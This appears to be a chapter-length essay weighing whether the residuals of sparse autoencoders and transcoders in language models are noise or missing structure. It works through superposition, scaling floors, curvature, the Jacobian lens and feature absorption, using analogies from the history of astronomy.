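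Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it because a new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than an established one. If scientists worked only on the best-tested theory, no alternative could ever catch up. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) adds that pursuit is not just acceptance with a lower threshold, because that would still favour the best-established theories. A theory with serious problems can be worth pursuing if it has the resources to solve problems that other theories cannot. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) notes that Laudan also distinguished pursuit and acceptance from rejecting a theory and from merely entertaining it. Scientists can also use a theory without believing it, as Newcomb did when he built Hall's corrections into his planetary tables.

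These distinctions make Kuhn's claim less troubling. A scientist who has a serious anomaly and no rival theory can believe the framework less, keep calculating with it, and put some effort into alternatives. Einstein worked on his theory of gravity for years before it gave the right figure for Mercury. Despite their verdict against MOND, Duerr and Wolf think that Popper's principles allow its supporters to keep developing it, and that they give others a reason to test gravity at low accelerations.

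Pursuing an idea still takes time and money, and almost any idea can seem promising to someone. The structure and cost tests are useful because scientists can apply them early. A proposal with a feasible way to search for an independent trace deserves more effort than one without. Scientists should usually wait for stronger evidence before accepting a proposal, such as the trace itself or a comparison with a rival that explains the same facts.

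## What does a feature dictionary say a neural network is made of?

Applying the five tests requires a specific proposal about what a neural network is made of. The most developed proposal is that a network's internal activity is a sum of many separate features, only a few of which are present at a time. Researchers train feature dictionaries to find those features.

### Activations and neurons

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model, for example, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights until the predictions are good. Engineers therefore know every step of the arithmetic,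 but not what the numbers stand for.

In some layers, the network applies a simple function to each number separately. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Researchers call these numbers neurons, and at first they seemed the natural units to study. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

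### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested a possible explanation called the superposition hypothesis, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. In a space with many dimensions, the overlaps can be small. On a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction, 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04. Interference also matters less if features are sparse, because overlapping features are then seldom present together.

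Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress 20 features into 5 numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by putting two features in opposite directions along the same line. The network stored more than five only if it had a ReLU at the end.

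*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the ReLU matters for one such pair. Suppose a network stores two on-or-off features in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. With a ReLU, a positive h can be read as the first feature and a negative h as the second, which fails only when both are on. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, this method accounts for 99% of each feature's variance, while the best method without a ReLU accounts for half.

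The experimenters chose the features in these toy networks, so they knew that superposition was occurring. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they can also arise without superposition. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45° to the directions of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

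Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose a network has one on-or-off neuron and has to predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron turns on for just one token, the network predicts that one perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time. Its average loss, or prediction error, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two of the tokens, the network always guesses between two, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two tokens.

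### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sums of a few features, it may be possible to work backwards from many activations to the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with two small calculations. In the notation that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, with slightly different names for the constants, it works like this:

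1. Encode. The SAE takes an activation x and calculates the strengths of its latents, f = σ(W_enc x + b). There are many more latents than numbers in x. The function σ, such as a ReLU, sets most of them to zero.
2. Decode. The SAE adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, to get the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec f + b′. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and together these columns are the dictionary.
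3. Train. An optimizer adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and b′ over a large number of activations to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

The first term is the squared error, and λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to have one fewer active latent. The residual is x − x̂.

The number of active latents changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to optimize, so early SAEs penalized the sum of the latents' strengths. For a single feature of true strength s and a direction of length 1, the SAE chooses the estimated strength f that minimizes (s − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = s − λ/2, so every strength comes out too low by λ/2, even if the direction is perfect. Later designs mostly avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of latents above their thresholds.

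To measure how much an SAE leaves out, researchers use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. FVU measures the size of the residual, not its importance to the network. He and colleagues compared SAEs with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The difference had little effect on FVU, but when they put the reconstructions back into the network in place of the real activations, it generally predicted text better with 160.

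### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues illustrate superposition with three features whose directions are 120° apart in a plane:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

Any two of these three directions overlap by −0.5. Suppose each feature is either off or on with strength 1, and an SAE has found exactly these directions. Its encoder calculates the overlap of x with each direction and applies a ReLU.

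| Features on | Activation x | Latents f | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.433) | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The ReLU removes the interference when one feature is on. With two on, the SAE activates the right latents, but each at half its true strength. With all three on, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no features are on. The residual is then zero, but the SAE misses all three features, and no other method could recover them from that activation.

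If exactly one feature is on 90% of the time, two are on the other 10%, and all features are equally likely to be on, then every activation has length 1 and the activations average to zero. The FVU is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

A wrong dictionary can have a lower error and be sparser. When the first and second features are on, the activation is exactly −w₃. If we add three latents that point along −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃, double the encoder's weights, and subtract 1 before the ReLU, the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, with one latent active each time instead of an average of 1.1. But half of its latents stand for pairs of features.

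### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE rebuilds the same activation it receives. A transcoder receives the input to one block of the network and predicts the block's output, so its residual is a prediction error. Its latents also make it easier to trace how one part of the network affects another. The direct contribution of one latent to a later one is the first latent's strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the later latent's encoder weights. This describes the transcoder's calculation, which matches the network's only as far as the transcoder is accurate. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to read and rebuild activations at several layers, so it does not have to relearn a feature at every layer where that feature persists.

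### From toy networks to large models

Sparse coding, the mathematical idea behind SAEs, goes back at least to the 1990s. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested it as one way to deal with superposition, alongside training networks that had none. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that the latents represent DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among other things. It also reports that a human rater who did not know which were latents and which were neurons found the latents much easier to interpret. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

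In 2023, Anthropic thought the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Several companies scaled the method up in 2024. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million were ever active. OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models and cautioned that many latents probably overlapped, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features.

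### A convenient description or the network's own units?

The claim that a dictionary explains a network can mean two things. The modest version is that the dictionary is a convenient description, because it breaks an activation into parts that people can name and use. The stronger version is that its latents are the network's own units, the quantities that later layers use and combine. Bricken and colleagues raised the question of whether the stronger version is true but took no position, although they thought that similar features in different networks suggested that features exist beyond any one model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still described it as unclear whether the superposition hypothesis was fundamentally valid or only useful. For this reason, many researchers say "latent" for what the SAE finds and keep "feature" for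 what the network is supposed to represent.

A feature dictionary can describe a network's activations correctly without identifying the features the network uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four latents would learn one for each combination, because it is trained to keep few latents active, and "blue square" takes one while "blue" plus "square" takes two. These four latents describe the activations correctly and could be used to detect blue squares, but they are not the features the network uses. Similarly, Ptolemy's circles were accurate enough for almanacs whether or not planets moved on circles.

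### Five assumptions

The stronger claim needs all five of the assumptions that Shi and colleagues identify behind sparse dictionary learning:

1. Features are linear. The network represents each feature as a direction and adds the directions when several features are present.
2. Features are one-dimensional. A single number is enough to describe how strongly a feature is present. Some networks appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which would take two.
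3. Features are sparse. Only a few are active on any input. An SAE tends to leave anything that is active all the time in the residual, because including it would incur the penalty on every input.
4. Features are local to a layer. If a network builds up a feature over several layers, an SAE at one layer sees only part of it.
5. The dictionary is identifiable. The activations determine one correct set of directions, apart from their order, sign and scale. In the example with three features they did not, since the training objective preferred six latents.

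The first four assumptions are about the network, while the fifth is about whether anyone could discover the network's features from activations alone. An SAE produces a dictionary whether or not these assumptions hold, so obtaining one is not evidence for them.

Each SAE design adds its own assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that a ReLU latent turns on when the activation crosses a flat boundary, so it cannot pick out a concept that no flat boundary separates from the rest. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts may need more than others. In tests on artificial clusters of points, each design failed when the data violated its assumptions. Switching designs can therefore reveal some concepts and hide others.

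In the terms used for older theories, the first four assumptions make up most of the ontology, while the size of the dictionary, the penalty λ and the quality of the training are auxiliary assumptions. Researchers who find a large residual can blame these auxiliary assumptions first and train a bigger dictionary, much as astronomers proposed another planet. They can keep doing this for a long time. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a sufficiently large and sparse dictionary would have one latent for every activation in the data. Such a dictionary would fit the data perfectly without explaining anything, as would a system with unlimited epicycles.

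### How a network differs from a solar system

Anthropic stresses that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Le Verrier, by contrast, could only observe Uranus. Rerunning an input also gives essentially the same numbers, so a residual is very unlikely to come from faulty measurement, which astronomers had to rule out first. "Noise" in an SAE's residual must therefore mean either activity without any useful pattern or error from how the SAE was fitted.

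Researchers can also build test cases with known answers, as Rayleigh did when he made nitrogen with and without argon. They can generate artificial activations from directions they have chosen, or train a network on the moves of chess or Othello games and check whether its dictionary contains the state of the board. These tests can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions. Passing them is weaker evidence that the method will work on a language model, whose features may be arranged differently. Even a chess network may use features that the experimenters did not list.

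Astronomers also had the advantage of Newton's law, which specified how hard a planet of a given mass and distance would pull, so a residual contained information about its cause. Researchers know a network's exact laws because they have its weights, and those laws reproduce every activation with no residual. But the laws do not specify how to divide an activation into features, and there may be more than one correct way to do so. One later part of a network might extract "elephant" from an activation while another extracts "large" from the same numbers, and a single list of units may not suit both.

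### How this changes the five tests

The structure test is easy to run on a network, but it is also easy to pass because the residual x − x̂ depends only on x. Anyone who knows the activation and the SAE can calculate it exactly. It is more informative to test whether a simple rule, such as a linear one, predicts the residual. Even then, the pattern may come from the SAE rather than the network. For example, a penalty on the sum of strengths leaves a regular residual along each active direction, just as OPERA's cable delayed every signal by the same amount.

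Interventions make it much quicker to look for an independent trace. Astronomers could not remove Neptune to see how Uranus's orbit would change. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary on activations alone, so they could use the network's output to check separately whether changing a latent had the effect its description implied. But a successful intervention does not prove that a latent is one of the network's units. Adding the "blue square" direction to the imagined network will make it respond as it would to a blue square, even though it reads colour and shape separately.

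Parameter counts matter less here than they did for epicycles. Each of the dictionary's 4,096 latents adds 1,025 adjustable numbers (512 encoder weights, 512 decoder weights and a constant), for a total of about 4.2 million. These are fitted to 8 billion activations, so ordinary overfitting is a smaller danger than it was for an astronomer with twelve observations. It matters more whether additional latents predict anything new, such as the effect of an intervention nobody has tried yet.

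Researchers can apply the unification test by training many networks and dictionaries and checking whether the same features recur, whereas astronomers had only one solar system. If the features do recur, the cause could still be mundane, as it was with the two Pioneers. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* points out that activations contain patterns from the training data that the network never uses. Two networks could therefore yield similar latents because their training text is similar.

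Rival dictionaries are also easy to produce, so researchers don't have to wait decades for an alternative to compare. However, they can't choose by fit alone, because the network's own weights would always fit best, and those are what they are trying to understand. If several dictionaries fit about equally well, the choice resembles the one between Copernicus's and Tycho's systems. The Apollo post suggests preferring the units that make the whole network's calculation simplest, with the fewest connections between them. That standard could favour one decomposition over another, but it requires researchers to study what the network does with its activations as well as the activations themselves.

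## Is what a feature dictionary leaves out noise or structure?

Much of what a feature dictionary leaves out is structure, since a simple linear rule can predict a good part of it, but researchers have not established what causes all of it. They call the residual "dark matter", which suggests missing features, and these are one possible explanation. The sparse autoencoder may also make mistakes with features it has learned, or some of the activity may not be a sparse sum of features.

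The residual is often large. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left out up to 35% of the variance in the activations, according to Shi and colleagues. A much smaller residual can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduce almost perfectly. They leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

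### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the structure test on published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They calculated the residual, the part each SAE left out, for about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear rule that predicts the residual from the activation on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The rule accounted for 15% to 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. These figures are averages over the activation's dimensions, which Shi and colleagues point out is not quite the same as a share of the total variance. A second linear rule, which predicted only the residual's squared length, accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in that length.

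If the residual were noise unrelated to the activation, both figures would be close to zero. Being able to predict the residual linearly also suggests that the SAE may be missing features. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others. The residual is then exactly that feature's contribution, and a linear function can predict it from the activation without error.

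Mistakes with known features can be much harder to predict this way. In the earlier example of three features 120° apart, the SAE had the right directions, but the residual was half the activation whenever two features occurred together and zero otherwise. The best linear rule always predicts that the residual is 5% of the activation, and it accounts for only a tenth of the residual's variance.

Engels and colleagues found that many SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this doesn't fully explain the rule's predictions. If the rule were only correcting for length, the residual it predicted would point in the same direction as the activation, with an overlap near 1, but the overlap was about 0.5.

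Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error at each token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error by one constant. They split the residual into the part the linear rule predicts and the part it misses, which they called nonlinear error. As the number of latents grew, the linear part shrank. The nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers they studied when the number of active latents was fixed, but fell somewhat in other layers.

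Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. One would expect both differences if the nonlinear part contained fewer unlearned features, but they are small.

### Does the error have a floor?

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers found that a formula for autoencoder error fitted their measurements much better when it included a constant, an amount of error that no number of latents would remove. They had expected the error to approach zero as they added latents, since a large enough autoencoder can reproduce its input perfectly. They did not fully understand why it didn't, but they guessed that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some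 pure noise.

As a control, they trained sparse autoencoders on random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. The error fell in proportion to d^(−0.04), where d is the number of latents. On activations from the language model GPT-2 small, it fell roughly as d^(−0.26). Ten times as many latents would remove 9% of the error on the random numbers and 45% of the error on GPT-2 small. This shows that unstructured data can make a sparse autoencoder improve very slowly as latents are added, but it doesn't show that the activations contain such data.

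For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a formula of the same kind, which Shi and colleagues give as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·d^(−0.317).

| Number of latents, d | FVU from the formula |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 |
| No limit | 0.186 |

The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation. The largest published SAEs for that layer have about a million latents, and the formula's value at that size is still well above the floor. According to the formula, an SAE would need about 47 million latents to come within 0.01 of the floor.

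A formula with no floor could also fit the same range. If part of the activation behaved like OpenAI's random numbers, the error from that part would fall by only about 15% between 16,000 and a million latents. With a handful of measurements, that decline would be hard to tell from a constant. The formula with a floor is therefore good evidence that adding latents brings diminishing returns, but not that every dictionary must leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained. This difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to pay for the next dictionary.

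### A circle made of straight lines

A curved feature could produce such diminishing returns. Suppose a network represents some quantity, such as the day of the week, as a point on a circle of radius 1, with all angles equally likely. A dictionary contains n directions, evenly spaced around the circle, and may use one latent at a time. The best choice is the nearest direction. If the point is at an angle θ from it, the best strength is cos θ and the squared residual is sin²θ. Averaging over all angles between −π/n and π/n gives

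FVU = ½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n).

For n = 8 this is about 5%, and for n = 64 it is 0.08%. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so the error approaches zero as n grows. But each latent stands for only a short arc of the circle, and a researcher who examined them one at a time might conclude that the network had 64 separate features.

If two neighbouring latents can be active together, the residual disappears. With eight directions, for example, a point at 20° is exactly 0.598 times the direction at 0° plus 0.484 times the direction at 45°. Four directions at right angles are enough, and with them even a simple ReLU encoder computes the correct strengths. The FVU is zero even though the dictionary represents one two-dimensional feature as four one-dimensional ones. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the ontology is right, as it was with epicycles.

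Surfaces with more dimensions take more latents to cover. To halve the distance between neighbouring directions on a surface with m dimensions, a dictionary needs about 2^m times as many latents. With one latent active, the error therefore falls as n^(−2/m), where n is the number of latents. In ten dimensions, ten times as many latents would remove only 37% of the error.

### The Geometric Wall

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of the activations explains why SAEs do worse at some layers than at others. They used 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls as the number of latents grows. They also estimated the curvature of the surface on which the activations approximately lie, and its dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one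 can move along it.

Curvature was the best single predictor of how quickly the error fell. In the larger model it accounted for 93% of the variation between layers, compared with 81% for dimension. Because both properties change gradually with depth, Zaher and colleagues tested whether they were merely indicating how deep a layer is. They left out blocks of neighbouring layers and used the rest to predict how quickly the error fell in the missing layers. Dimension and curvature together predicted this better than any formula based on depth.

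In a real network, dimension and curvature tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Zaher and colleagues therefore generated 150 artificial surfaces and varied the two properties independently. They trained SAEs on each surface with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active. The table gives the share of the variation that each property explained among surfaces with at least seven dimensions.

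| Predictor | How quickly the error falls | Error with 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell as latents were added, as the argument about covering a surface would suggest. The error that remained with the largest SAE depended more on curvature. The SAEs made almost no error on 13 completely flat surfaces.

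The evidence for an actual wall in the Gemma models is weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two common sizes, which is too few to fit a floor reliably. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at six layers, three in each model. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. Chance would produce the right order in both models once in 36 times, so this result is only suggestive. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist with unlimited latents. The circle is a reason to doubt that it would, because the circle is curved and its error still falls to zero.

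### Small residuals can have large effects

FVU measures only size, so it counts even activity that the network does not use. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no effect on its output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output used two.

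The opposite case is more worrying, because a small residual could contain something the network depends on. One way to check is to replace the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse its predictions become. Engels and colleagues report that Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. The excess disappeared in later experiments with a fairer comparison, which used changes that pointed from one real activation towards another. In Engels and colleagues' own tests, the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual each did damage roughly in proportion to their size, so size was a reasonable guide to importance in that setting.

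Explained variance was a worse guide when researchers replaced several layers at once. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs for the language model Pythia-1.4B that explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better.

Errors can also accumulate from one layer to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder that had 10 million latents. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to correct the transcoder's errors, so that the combined calculation matched the original model. They then traced how the words of the prompt influenced the model's next token. Shi and colleagues report that 39% of this influence, weighted by strength, passed through at least one error node.

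The share is high partly because influence travels through several steps. Measured one connection at a time, about 20% of the influence came from error nodes, and the average path had 2.3 steps. If each step has a 20% chance of starting at an error node, the share of paths that include one is

1 − 0.8^2.3 ≈ 40%,

close to the 39% that the researchers measured. With separate transcoders for each layer, the figures were 22% per connection, 3.7 steps and 63% overall. The newer transcoder therefore improved the total mainly by shortening the paths. A matching output is also no evidence that the latents explain the calculation, since the error nodes guarantee the match.

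### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers found a small component with a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which assigns every token in a model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving an activation slightly along the direction for "soccer", for example, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later in the text. To find these directions, the researchers calculated how small changes to activations affect the final layer and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts.

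They obtained a vector for each of many concepts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tell them about the concept, recording the activation just before the answer, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector as closely as they could by adding up 16 of the lens's directions, and separated out the remainder. The approximation typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

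To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another. Swapping only the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part. They scaled both changes to the same size, so the difference came from their direction. Even the large part's small effect disappeared when the researchers kept it from changing the activation along the lens's directions at later layers.

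This test favored the lens, because the researchers built it from effects on the model's words and then measured which word the model produced. The other 93% may matter for tasks that do not involve naming a concept. In a separate experiment, when they suppressed the strongest lens directions in each activation, the model did much worse at questions that required several steps of reasoning, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The percentages also depend on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a few noisy positions distorted the original averages. Their improved lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

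The two experiments show that an SAE could reproduce more than 90% of a concept's variance and still omit nearly everything that determines whether the model can name the concept. They do not show that SAEs actually miss this component, because neither experiment measured an SAE's residual.

### Missing features, poor fitting or wrong assumptions?

Missing features almost certainly account for part of the residual. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. The residual's linear part also shrinks as dictionaries grow, as it should if the new latents represent features that were missing before.

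If dictionaries lack room for rare features, an SAE that covers only one subject should leave less out. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of similar size, and what they left out was smaller and less linearly predictable. One would expect both changes if the medical SAEs had learned features that the general ones lacked.

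Some of the improvement may be overfitting, since O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million tokens from a dataset of about 50 million. A narrower subject also gives the SAE less to represent. The result supports training a separate dictionary for each subject, but it does not show that a single dictionary could cover everything the network represents.

Poor fitting is harder to assess. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's directions and number of active latents fixed and searched for better strengths. This reduced the total FVU by only 3–5% and left its nonlinear part almost unchanged. So a weak encoder is not the main problem, though the directions could still be slightly wrong.

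They also tested their interpretation on artificial activations, which they built from an SAE's reconstructions so that they knew the true features. When they added noise to the SAE's output, the noise appeared mostly in the nonlinear part. This suggests that the nonlinear part of a real residual may consist largely of errors that the SAE introduces, regardless of the network's features. But the method gave misleading results when they built the artificial activations from random directions, so it may not be reliable for real activations either.

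The main evidence for wrong assumptions is the error that larger dictionaries fail to remove. Engels and colleagues estimate a floor for this error that is higher than the nonlinear part alone. They suggest that the difference is dense activity, which is present on nearly every input and so violates the assumption of sparsity. This argument is uncertain because the floor is extrapolated. The results on curvature also give reason to doubt that a sparse sum of single directions is the right description, but they too show slow improvement rather than a limit.

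I think missing features are the best-supported of the three explanations, but they probably don't account for the whole residual. An SAE with the right directions can still produce nonlinear errors, as the example with three features showed, so the nonlinear part of the residual doesn't prove that the ontology is wrong. Four latents can reproduce a circle perfectly, so the residual can shrink even when the ontology is wrong. To tell whether the ontology is right, researchers have to examine the latents and what the network does with them.

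## Are the features in a dictionary real units of the network?

Trained dictionaries find things that a network has learned, but there is little evidence that their individual latents are the network's own units. If they are, they should pass two of the earlier tests. They should show up in evidence other than the activations they were trained to reconstruct, and adding more of them should lead to new predictions.

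### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how much variance it explains and by whether its latents have clear descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these criteria are.

The first experiment used artificial activations made by adding up features chosen in advance, which were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other designs recovered almost none and still explained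 about 67% of the variance.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near random values. The table gives their results for SAEs with 160 active latents. Concept detection measures how accurately one can predict whether a text has some property from the best latent or the best five, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can change the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others.

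| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection, one latent | Concept detection, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. In this test, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict which passages activate it.

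These results count less against the trained SAE than they might seem to. No single baseline matches it in every column, and fixing the directions completely made causal editing much worse. The directions kept "near" their starting values could still learn a good deal. Each had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could reach an overlap of about 0.6 with almost any other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in this network's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02.

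The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and most of the baselines had a trained encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a latent's direction is right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

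### Where trained dictionaries won

A network trained on transcripts of chess games is given only the moves, but it has to track the board to predict legal moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tests whether dictionaries recover the board from such a network. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a measure of how well the best single latent identifies each property of the board, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights. For rebuilding the whole board in new games, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

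This is an independent trace, because the SAEs were trained without the board positions. It shows that the network had learned about the board, but not that the network divides the board up as the latents do. The dictionaries also missed some of the information in the network, since linear classifiers trained on the known positions scored 0.98 on both measures.

A second success concerns sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small usually continues with the other name, and researchers know much of the circuit that does this. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested whether changing a few latents has the same effect as swapping in the activation from a different sentence. Dictionaries with random directions did much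 worse than trained ones. This is better evidence that the learned directions matter, though a different set of latents that worked equally well would also pass the test.

If dictionary features were the units a network uses for a task, the same features should also recur across examples of that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that individual neurons mostly do not recur across examples, and they report preliminary evidence that dictionary features do no better.

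### When training favours the wrong latents

Suppose a network has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Their directions, w₁ and w₂, are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when it is on. The second is on only when the first is. Shi and colleagues describe a set of two-latent dictionaries for this case, which they take from work by David Chanin and colleagues:

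f₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂)·x), with direction w₁
f₂ = ReLU(w₂·x), with direction w₂ + δw₁

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. For other S-words x is w₁, so only the first latent is active and the reconstruction is exact. For "short" x is w₁ + w₂, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂,

which is also exact, whatever δ is.

| δ | f₁ on "short" | f₂ on "short" | Sum of strengths | Error |
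|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true features correspond to δ = 0. But a penalty on the sum of strengths falls as δ rises, so within this set training favours δ = 1, where the "short" latent also represents S and the S latent is inactive on "short". Researchers call this absorption. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours absorption, because one latent is active instead of two. Many SAEs fix the length of each direction at 1, which reduces the advantage of absorption but doesn't remove it, since the sum still falls from 2 to 1.41.

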